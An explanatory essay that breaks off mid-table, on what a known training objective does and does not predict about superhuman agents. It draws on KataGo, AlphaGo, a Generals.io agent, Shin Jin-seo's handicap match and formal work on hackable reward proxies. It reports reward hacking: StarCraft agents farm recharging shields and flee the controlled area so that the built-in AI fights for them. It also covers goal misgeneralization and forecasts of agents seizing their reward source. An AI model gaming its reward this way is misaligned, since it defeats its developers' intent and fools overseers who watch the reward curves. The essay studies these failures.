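# What a known training objective does and does not guarantee about a superhuman agent's behavior

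## What a training objective is and what people predict from it

A training objective is the quantity that a training process adjusts an AI agent to increase, such as the number of games it wins. An agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it. Its designers usually know the objective exactly, because they wrote it. It is much harder to know what the agent learned, which is stored in millions of numbers that nobody can simply read. So people predict the agent's behavior from its objective. For example, they expect a program that was rewarded for winning at Go to win. People make the same kind of argument in disputes about more powerful systems. Optimists infer that an agent rewarded for good behavior will behave well, while pessimists infer from the same objective that it will pursue the reward itself, regardless of the harm to people around it. To judge either inference, we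 need to know what an objective does during training and exactly what is being predicted.

### Reward, policy and distribution shift

A toy example from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. An agent learns to find its way through mazes, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. The environment gives the agent a number for what it did, the *reward*: 1 if it reaches a door and 0 if it does not. The rule that turns what the agent sees into its next step is its *policy*. A neural network computes this rule, and the numbers inside the network, its *weights*, determine what the rule is. Training runs the agent through many mazes and shifts the weights so that the choices that led to reward become more likely. The objective is usually the expected total reward:

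$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim D}\big(\text{total reward in maze } m \text{ under the policy with weights } \theta\big)$$

Here $D$ is the *training distribution*, which determines how often each kind of maze appears in training. $J$ is an average over $D$, so a kind of maze that never appears doesn't affect it.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent encounters in training and those it encounters in use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models it as a change from one distribution over levels to another, where a level is one version of the environment, such as a single maze. Suppose some mazes have a blue door and a red object that is not a door. These mazes make up a fraction α of the training distribution and a fraction β of the mazes encountered in use. A policy that goes to doors earns an average reward of 1 in both settings.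 A policy that goes to red things earns 1 − α in training and 1 − β in use. If α is 0.001 and β is 0.99, the policies' average rewards differ by only 0.001 during training, when the weights can still be corrected, and by 0.99 in use. If α is zero, both policies earn the same reward in training, so the reward does not favor either one.

### How KataGo learns to play Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player with more points at the end wins. The second player receives extra points, called *komi*, typically 7.5. KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human in ordinary games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes it in detail. KataGo learns in a loop, as does DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose method it adapts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement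 Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, starting from random play.

The loop starts with the network, which takes in a board position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The probabilities serve as move proposals.

Search then improves on the proposals. KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current board and walks down the tree. At every position along the way it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

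$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average estimate over all positions examined so far beyond that move, on a scale that runs roughly from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. $P(c)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(c)$ is the number of passes that have gone through it, and $N$ is the total over all moves available there. Suppose a position has only two legal moves. After 100 passes, move A has a value of 0.10, a probability of 0.6 and 80 passes, and move B has a value of 0.05, a probability of 0.4 and 20 passes. The formula gives about 0.18 for A and 0.26 for B, so the next pass explores B even though A has the higher average so far. If B then turns out well, its average rises and the search sends more passes through it. The number of positions examined before a move is the program's *visits*, and the search returns a new set of move probabilities based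 on how many visits each move received.

The next step is *self-play*, in which the program plays whole games against itself, using search to choose moves for both sides. Random noise in the proposals makes it try moves it would otherwise neglect. When a game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which in AlphaZero is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The last step changes the weights. AlphaZero reduces the quantity

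$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the network's forecast of the result, **p** its move probabilities and **π** the probabilities that the search returned. The opening term shrinks as the forecasts get closer to the real results. The middle term shrinks as the network's own proposals come to match what the search preferred, and the rest keeps the weights small. KataGo's version has the same structure, with extra forecasts such as the final margin and who will own each point of the board. Wu's explanation for why these help is that a bare win or loss leaves the network guessing which part of the board went wrong. A new KataGo network takes over the self-play games only after it wins at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one. The main run lasted 19 days and produced 4.2 million games.

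That formula does not include games won as a quantity to increase. The network learns to predict results, including its own losses, and to copy the search. The push to win comes mainly from the search, which uses the predictions to choose among moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes each training step as designed to improve the policy. This description of intent leaves open whether the policy improves in every kind of position.

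KataGo's search also aims at more than winning. It maximizes a win term of +1 or −1 plus a smaller term for the margin, because Wu wanted the program to be useful for analyzing human games and for handicap games. With the setting from the start of the main run, on a full-size board where the predicted score is even, a win by 19.5 points has a value of about 1.25 and a win by half a point about 1.01. That difference adds as much to the total as a 12-percentage-point rise in the chance of winning. "Trained to win" is a fair summary of this program, but it leaves out the margin.

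Wu deliberately varied the training games in some respects. Between 37.5% and 50% of games used the full 19-by-19 board, and the rest used smaller boards, down to 9 by 9. Komi varied, and in 5% of games it varied widely. Another 5% were handicap games, and some games began with odd openings or branched off into moves the program would not normally choose. The opponent varied far less, because the same network played both sides in each game.

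### Objectives that steer the agent and objectives that only shaped it

An objective can be used at two different times. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, computed one while it played. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes its design as a search function that looks ahead and an evaluation function that gives each position a numeric score. According to Silver and colleagues, the score in programs of this type depends on features that experts handcrafted, such as material and king safety. The program picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Anyone who reads the code can see what the program is searching for, and if a programmer reversed the sign of the score, the program would play to lose from its next move on.

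The maze agent's reward, by contrast, was used only to adjust its weights during training, so reversing the sign of the reward afterward would not change the agent's steps. Hubinger and colleagues write that the output of a trained system "no longer depends on the base objective", their term for the training objective. They compare such a system to a bottle cap, which its designers optimized to hold water in but which does not optimize anything itself.

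In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) builds on this fact to argue more generally that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Those computations might concern doors or trash cans and need not concern reward at all. Turner is responding to the many readers who conclude that a trained agent wants reward because textbooks describe reinforcement learning, the kind of training discussed here, as learning to maximize a reward signal. The argument covers only methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without using a model of the environment to look ahead.

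Even within that limit, a network can learn to track reward while it runs. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left, and keeps pulling left if the reward moves to the right lever after training. A network that receives its own past rewards as input, and has trained through many such swaps, can learn to switch levers after a few failures, even with its weights frozen. The two networks had the same objective but learned different kinds of policy because their designs and training conditions differed. The objective alone therefore does not show whether anything like it operates inside the trained agent.

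KataGo combines hand-written search, like Deep Blue's, with a learned network, like the maze agent's. The search explicitly looks for high-value moves at run time. Where it reaches the end of a game, it uses the true result. But a game of Go can run to well over 200 moves, so from most positions the search stops long before the end and relies on the network's estimate, which comes entirely from training. Reversing the sign of the values in the search would make KataGo steer toward positions it rates as lost, while the network went on proposing good moves. Hubinger and colleagues discuss designs like this, which combine hand-written search with a learned estimate of the objective. They think such a design removes some ways for the agent's goal to drift from the objective, but they warn that the training data still do not determine what the estimate will be in unfamiliar situations.

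The balance also depends on the number of visits. Without search, KataGo plays the network's proposals without computing a value first. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network of late 2022 plays at about the level of a top-100 European player in that mode, and is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits a move. A prediction about KataGo therefore has to specify the number of visits.

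### The claim in full

"It was trained to win, so it will win" leaves out most of what one would need to check it. Written out, the claim is:

> An agent trained on objective *O* by process *P* will do *B* in situations *S*, against opponents *A*, with probability at least *p*.

A statement with all these places filled is a *behavioral guarantee*. Wu's paper contains the data for one. KataGo played 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had beaten top professionals, with both sides searching 1,600 positions a move. KataGo won 239 games, or 60%, so its true win rate is probably between about 55% and 65%. This gives a modest guarantee with clear limits, in which *B* is winning, *S* is games under the match conditions, *A* is a single program at a single setting, and *p* is about 0.55.

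The value of *p* can be much higher if it only has to hold on average over *S* and *A* than if it has to hold separately for every member of them. An agent that always beats 999 of 1,000 possible opponents and always loses to the remaining one wins with probability 0.999 against an opponent drawn at random, but the largest *p* that holds against every opponent is zero.

### Four predictions in one sentence

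People who say that the agent "will win" may mean any of four predictions, each of which needs its own evidence, and they often switch between them without noticing.

The mildest prediction is that the agent will usually get the result that training rewarded, in situations like those it trained in. Match results are direct evidence about this if the opponents and conditions resemble those the prediction covers.

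A prediction of the action states which move the agent will make. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, and Plaat recalls that some of its moves greatly surprised the commentators. A spectator could have predicted the winner without predicting those moves. Anyone who could name all of a superhuman program's moves in advance could play at its level by following the predictions. Predicting the agent's moves requires a record of what it does in closely similar positions, or a copy of the agent to run.

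The worst case is how the agent performs in the situation or against the opponent that suits it least. For a two-player game, the usual measure is *exploitability*, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against a fixed policy than it would if both sides played perfectly. Average results do not reveal this, because the agent may never have played the opponent that would exploit it most. KataGo's record against other programs and people looked excellent until Wang and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat it. A worst-case prediction has to be supported by a proof or by a determined search for such an opponent.

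The prediction that matters most in arguments about advanced AI is what the agent will pursue in new situations. The door-seeking and red-seeking policies succeed equally well in mazes where every door is red, but behave differently elsewhere. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent stays competent after a distribution shift but pursues something other than the training objective. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* collects the rival forecasts that people make for powerful agents. Some expect an agent that pursues reward for its own sake, others a bundle of habits tied to particular contexts, and others an agent with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. People can defend each forecast on the same grounds, that such an agent could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral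 selection model*, adds that near-identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on the motive behind it. High reward in training therefore cannot show which forecast is right. That requires evidence from situations in which the candidate goals call for different actions, or from inside the network.

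## Judging the prediction that the agent will succeed

A training objective is most useful for predicting that the agent will usually get the result that training rewarded. A poor chess player watching a top program can have no idea what it will do next and still be almost sure that it will win. Arguments about superhuman AI often start from this fact, so we need to know why it holds and what it depends on.

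### Predicting the result without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a character with superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told Vinge that nobody could write such a story. Authors can't work out what a character much smarter than themselves would do. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, applies the same idea to agents. It holds that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Otherwise they could play just as well by making the moves they predicted.

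The principle needs its condition about perfect play because anyone can learn the best moves in tic-tac-toe, so no program can be superhuman at it. The principle also covers only prediction without a machine's help. A reader objects in a comment below the entry that a patient person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, and running a copy of the program is quicker, but a copy predicts the agent's moves only in situations that someone has thought to give it.

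Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how an observer becomes less sure of a program's next move and more sure of the final result as evidence of the program's strength grows. A thought experiment with an imaginary program named RandomBlue explains how both can happen even though the moves determine the result.

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns, its opponent assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 moves and the opponent has no idea which is best, each might get 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities. The opponent therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. This is because the probabilities reflect what the opponent doesn't know about the position, and Deep Blue chooses its moves using calculations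 that the opponent hasn't done.

The difference becomes visible when a move comes as a surprise. Say the player gave a 3% chance to a move that leaves the program's queen open to capture. If RandomBlue makes this move, the player has probably won a queen. If Deep Blue makes it, the player should suspect a trap, because (leaving exact ties aside) Deep Blue picks a move $z$ only if

$$V(z) > V(y) \quad \text{for every other legal move } y$$

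where $V$ is Deep Blue's own estimate of how good a move is. Its search must have rated the odd-looking move above every move that the player thought strong. So a surprise from Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, while a surprise from RandomBlue is good news.

This reasoning assumes that Deep Blue chooses moves for their chance of winning and that it estimates that chance better than the player does. If a program's estimates are worse than its opponent's in some kind of position, its surprising moves there may be mistakes.

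### From chess programs to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superhuman AI, extend the argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that it will beat a human player, even though nobody can predict its moves. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, their actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward."

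The prediction that the agent will succeed doesn't specify what it will succeed at. To predict the outcome, we also have to know the agent's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. But when a reward only adjusted an agent's weights during training, the training objective is only evidence about the agent's goal, and there are serious doubts about whether such agents pursue their training objectives at all.

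The comparison with Stockfish therefore does not favor either side in disputes about advanced AI. An optimist can assume that a superintelligence aims to be helpful and conclude that it will be extremely helpful, while a pessimist can assume that it aims to get reward and conclude that it will take control of whatever supplies the reward. Both use the same argument about competence, but each adds an assumption about the agent's goal that needs separate evidence.

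The agent's record might supply that evidence. Arbital suggests that if the results of an agent's past actions have a compact description, an observer can guess that it describes the agent's goal and predict similar results. The guess is weak when several goals would have produced the same record, as with the maze agent that only ever saw red doors.

Some predictions about an agent don't require knowing its goal. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which people find a well-designed alien machine. They could guess that its metal pipes need to keep their shape and that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the machine was for. Similarly, an observer may be surer of a capable agent's methods than of its goals. That could support a forecast that the agent will gather and use energy efficiently, for example, but not a forecast of what it will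 use the energy for.

### Why AlphaGo gave away points

A known objective can explain behavior that would otherwise look like a mistake, provided the program uses that objective to choose its moves. On May 23, 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explaining at the press conference that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning," not the size of the win. Hassabis said that, given a choice, AlphaGo takes the path to victory it rates as most certain.

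Suppose one move keeps a 10-point lead with a 3% risk of losing the game, and another cuts the lead to half a point with a 1% risk. A player who wants a big win prefers the 10-point lead. A program that maximizes its chance of winning chooses the half-point lead, because that move gives it a 99% chance of winning instead of 97%.

Safety cannot explain every lost point. Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself, often found the winning side letting a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point over roughly the last 20 moves. The win was never in danger, so giving up those points did not make it safer. But a program that counts only wins gives the same value to every move that is certain to win, however many points the move keeps. We can therefore predict from the objective that AlphaGo will be indifferent between such moves, but not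 which of them it will play.

A spectator who knew only that AlphaGo was "trained to play Go well" would probably have expected it to win by as much as possible. Its exact objective, maximizing the chance of winning, gives a better prediction, which can be tested against later programs. Leela Zero, an open-source program with the same objective, also played weaker moves when ahead and won by a little. KataGo's search adds a term for the margin. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, an interview published in August 2026, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that KataGo no longer plays such slack moves and prefers to win by a few more points. This is good evidence that the objective shapes endgame play. But these programs search for high-value moves while they play, so the evidence is weaker for agents whose objective was used only in training.

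According to VentureBeat, nobody noticed the habit in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, because every game ended in resignation and nobody counted the points.

### Measuring strength

The objective alone gives no reason to expect success. AlphaZero had the same objective at the start of training, when it played at random, as it did when it beat the best chess programs. To predict that an agent will win, we also need evidence that it is stronger than its opponent.

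In many games the usual measure is the *Elo rating*, which assigns each player a single number based on past results. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In a game without draws, $E$ is the chance of winning. Every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten.

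| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Game results correct the ratings. After each game, a player's rating changes by $K$ times the difference between the actual and expected scores, where $K$ is a constant, often 10 for strong chess players. With $K = 10$, a player with an expected score of 0.76 gains 2.4 points for a win and drops 7.6 for a loss, so a rating that is too high soon falls.

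The table shows that being 99% sure the agent will win a single game requires a rating lead of about 800 points. The formula also assumes that one number describes each player's strength, so it fails for opponents that are weak in general but beat one particular agent, such as those that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo.

### A superhuman agent that lost a quarter of its games

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players spread their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only their own territory and the squares next to it, and both move at the same time, twice a second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent to play it by self-play in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The agent's reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing for intermediate steps such as gaining territory.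 After training it for seven days on four graphics processors, they ran it on the game's public ladder for two months without changing its weights.

The agent came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Its most informative opponent was a player with the username Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best of all time. The agent won 189 of their games and lost 67, a win rate of 74%. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap gives

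$$d = 400 \log_{10} \frac{189}{67} \approx 180 \text{ points}$$

The agent deserves to be called superhuman, but it still lost about a quarter of its games against one human player. Against shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating, it won 32 games and lost 18. That 64% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 100 points, but with only 50 games, the true win rate could be as low as 51%.

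These results fit the ratings from the whole ladder. Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's Elo rating from all 173,776 ranked games in the period and found the agent 137 to 156 points ahead of the strongest other player, depending on $K$. Under the Elo formula, this lead gives an expected score of 69% to 71%, which lies between the agent's results against the two top humans. The check is only partly independent, because most of the agent's games against those two players also went into the ratings.

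The agent also lost to much weaker players. It lost 40 of 346 games, or about 12%, against humans rated below 80, while the best humans are rated above 100. This is probably partly because the bases start in random places that the opponent can't see. Even a perfect player would sometimes guess wrong about where to attack or defend, and would lose some games as a result.

Even a perfect record would not guarantee that the agent will win. The agent won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, the strongest hand-coded program. But a player with a true win rate of 95% would often win 13 straight games, and the streak is consistent with a rate as low as about 79%. Against another program, zero v3, the agent won 22 games and lost one because an internet connection failed. Anyone predicting results rather than good moves has to allow for such failures.

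When Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman, they mean that it led the standings and the recalculated ratings, beat every rating band more often than not, and was significantly ahead of both top humans. All of this concerns who is stronger, and the chance of winning a given contest depends on the contest. If the agent's chance in each game against Mithraaaa is 74% and the games are independent, its chance of winning a best-of-three match is

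$$p^2(3 - 2p) \approx 0.83$$

and it would almost certainly win more than half of the next hundred games. "It will win" is a risky prediction about the next game and a very safe one about the hundred, although the agent and its objective are the same in both.

The same reward doesn't reliably produce such an agent. In an earlier project, Straka and Schmid found that self-play with only the win/loss reward settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Their agent zero v3, which also received rewards for intermediate progress, beat the version without them in 71.9% of games. The later agent didn't need these extra rewards, but it had far more efficient software and long training. It also started on easy games, with the two bases close together, because an untrained agent on a full-sized map almost never finds the enemy base and so has almost no wins to learn from. Someone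 who knew only the reward could not have predicted which project would produce a superhuman player.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In Go, both players can see the whole position, and the gap between programs and people is wider. Even so, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a large handicap in his favor. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the handicap.

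Shin resigned the opening game on July 17 after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. On July 19 he won by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), in the same newspaper, described this as the first win by any professional over KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap. Shin won the deciding game on July 21 by 11.5 points, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网, which cited the news agency Yonhap.

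Under the two-stone handicap, Shin placed two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. KataGo also received only half a point of komi, instead of the usual 7.5. Together these gave Shin a lead of about 18.5 points. Shin also had more time. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. The organizers left off KataGo's handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively against weaker opponents. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course from the online Go school Go Magic, explains that the handicap and extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, since humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

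In the opening game, KataGo, the stronger player, made a first move so unusual that Morse, who was watching, assumed handicap mode was on. Shin drew a similar conclusion, played too defensively, then attacked too hard to make up for it, and lost. Anyone can download and run KataGo, but according to Morse it would very rarely choose that move with the match settings. KataGo's search includes a little randomness, so even a copy of the program does not always predict its moves.

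For the next game Shin chose a long, complicated corner sequence he had memorized. It filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterward that at one point he thought he was losing. In the last game he avoided big fights and deliberately gave up some of his lead for simpler positions. None of this relied on the weakness that Wang and colleagues had found in KataGo. When Lantz asked about it, Morse said it was "not at all part" of Shin's wins. But Shin did use knowledge of how KataGo works, since he had studied the corner sequence with KataGo's recommendations.

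The claim that KataGo was superhuman rests on even games, and this match included none, so the result does not refute it. If the organizers needed two extra stones and a large time advantage to make the contest fair, those concessions are a rough measure of KataGo's superiority, and the organizers should have expected a close result.

The match does show that a stronger player cannot be relied on to win from every starting position. 观察者网 reported that Shin had an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start. Such estimates normally come from a Go program and assume that both players are as strong as the program. The side that is behind can have a much better chance against a human. Morse says that FineArt, another top program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals while giving them two stones. Those games start from nearly the same position as Shin's, but the forecast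 for the program changes from almost certain defeat to probable victory because its opponent is a human professional instead of an equally strong program.

If KataGo's chance had also been 90% in each game against Shin, it would have lost two or more games out of three only about 3% of the time. So 90% was probably too high for this match. That is unsurprising, because Shin is much stronger than the average professional and had hours to think, while FineArt's opponents get a minute per move. Three games can't narrow the figure much further, since one win in three is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

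The final margin doesn't show how Shin would have done with a smaller handicap. He began about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he lost only about 7 points over the whole game, close to the komi in an even game. Morse mentions that this might suggest Shin could have kept the game close with a much smaller handicap, in which he played first and KataGo received no komi, but doesn't believe it. A player who is far ahead can play safe, simple moves that would lose a closer game, and KataGo was playing without the setting designed for catching up.

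Morse also thinks that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was better. This is one expert's opinion, but a program can be superhuman overall without being better than humans at every part of the game.

The sponsors hope to hold a match every year. According to Morse, next time they may let KataGo compute during its opponent's turns and switch on handicap mode, while keeping the two stones. These changes would probably raise KataGo's chance of winning even if its weights and training objective stayed the same.

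## Checking whether the reward matches the result that was wanted

Evidence that an agent is strong is a reason to expect it to get a lot of whatever training rewarded. But the reward usually only approximates what the people who rely on the agent want, so the agent can score extremely well and still not produce the result they thought was guaranteed.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each unit of an army. The researchers wanted the agents to learn to defeat the enemy together, and rewarded them for damaging the health or shields of enemy units. One faction, the Protoss, has shields that recharge. The agents repeatedly damaged these shields and let them recharge, instead of killing the Protoss units when they could. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, describes this behavior in *AI Finds A Way*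 (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers.

Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 50 points of shield, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing the unit at once earns 150. Draining its shield four times, letting it recharge in between, earns 200 and leaves the unit alive so the agents can earn more. It would have been correct to predict that the agents would earn high reward, but not that they would try to win the battle. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

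*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes two gaps between what developers intend and what they get. Training may produce an agent that falls short of the best possible score, because data, computing time and network size are limited. Separately, the objective may fail to capture what the developers meant. More training can narrow the first gap but not the second, and a stronger agent may find loopholes that a weaker one would have missed.

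The mismatch can also come from how often each situation appears in training. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) discusses a self-driving car that learns by predicting what human drivers do. Suppose human drivers always steer around a certain hazard, but the car's network gives that choice a probability of only 50%. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 0.69 here. If the hazard appears in one of every 100,000 moments, it adds only 0.000007 to the average penalty. This network can still score better than a safer one if it is very slightly better at predicting where people drive on a wide, empty road.

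### Why a rising reward is not a check

The StarCraft researchers also ran into a loophole unrelated to damage. Jakob Foerster recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that, in experiments without the extra reward, the agents' reward was going up and the team thought training was working. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well.

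Here the reward tracked the right result, but the researchers had assumed that the agents would do the fighting. They fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues sort such cases by whether the flaw lies in the reward or in the environment, but they admit that the line is blurry, since a penalty for leaving the area would also have worked. Both kinds of flaw matter equally for predicting behavior, because what an agent can gain depends on both the reward and everything the environment allows.

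The reward curve looked just as it would have if the agents had learned to fight. To check a reward, someone has to watch what the agent does or measure the wanted result with a metric that training does not use.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Could a designer rule out reward hacking in advance by choosing the reward carefully? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a mathematical question. They compare the *true reward*, which measures what people want, with a *proxy*, the reward that training uses. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

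$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a switch within the set that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward. Ties are allowed, so the proxy may score two policies equally even when their true rewards differ.

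Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the rewards are hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but it leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom looks safer. Consider three policies:

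| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| B: clean the attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |

A scores higher than B on the proxy and the same on the true reward, and A and B each score higher than C on both rewards. So no switch among these three raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that the same holds for all eight combinations of rooms the robot could clean.

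The robot could also choose at random. Policy D follows A with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, so it earns 1.5 on average under both rewards. Switching from B to D raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.5, so the pair is hackable once random choice is allowed.

The same argument works in general. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy must be best on both and some policy worst on both. A mixture can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's average on each reward rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the highest. Any other policy therefore matches the mixture on the proxy at some λ = α and on the true reward at some λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them scores higher than that policy on one reward and lower on the other, which makes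 the pair hackable. For policy B, α is 0.5 and β is 1, and the halfway mixture is D.

So α and β must be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same value and so cannot guide training. This argument relies on a policy that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. Skalse and colleagues use a different argument to prove the same result for policies whose action probabilities at each step depend only on the current situation. Their proof covers environments with finitely many situations and actions.

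The result also holds if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that hardly ever act at random. It does not hold for finite lists of policies, such as the eight fixed cleaning plans, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists. But a neural network that outputs probabilities can represent far more than a short list of fixed plans.

The theorem shows that a proxy isn't necessarily safe to optimize just because it is a simplified version of what people want, but it doesn't show that hacking will happen. Policy D is an odd thing for a robot to learn, and training on the proxy would lead away from it toward A. Training might also lead to cleaning all three rooms, because the proxy reward is the same whether or not the robot cleans the kitchen. Under the definition, a pair can be hackable merely because some policy does something very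 good that the proxy doesn't measure. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so the existence of such a policy is no cause for concern.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the definition as too restrictive for a similar reason. It argues that a good definition should apply only to proxies that were reasonable in the first place, and should set a threshold of true reward below which the outcome counts as a failure. Experimental results are more mixed than the theorem suggests. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence about what further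 training will do.

Maier and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion for general-purpose AI, which is that developers need to limit how far they optimize such systems. They argue that nobody can describe the gap between the objective and the developers' intent precisely, so nobody can tell it apart from the kind of gap that leads to collapse under strong optimization, or find the breaking point in advance. This is a good reason not to assume that a proxy is safe, but being unable to rule out a collapse is not evidence that one will occur. Their view that collapse is plausibly the default needs evidence from the policies that training actually reaches, and so does the optimistic view that a proxy is close enough.

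### Hide-and-seek

In self-play, an opponent can punish bad strategies, which might seem to protect against them. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used self-play in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* to train agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents can grab, move and lock the boxes and ramps, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

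A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody gets any reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get 1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents that go too far outside the play area get −10. No part of the reward depends on what the agents do with boxes or ramps. They nevertheless learned to use both, in six stages:

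| Games played | New behavior |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
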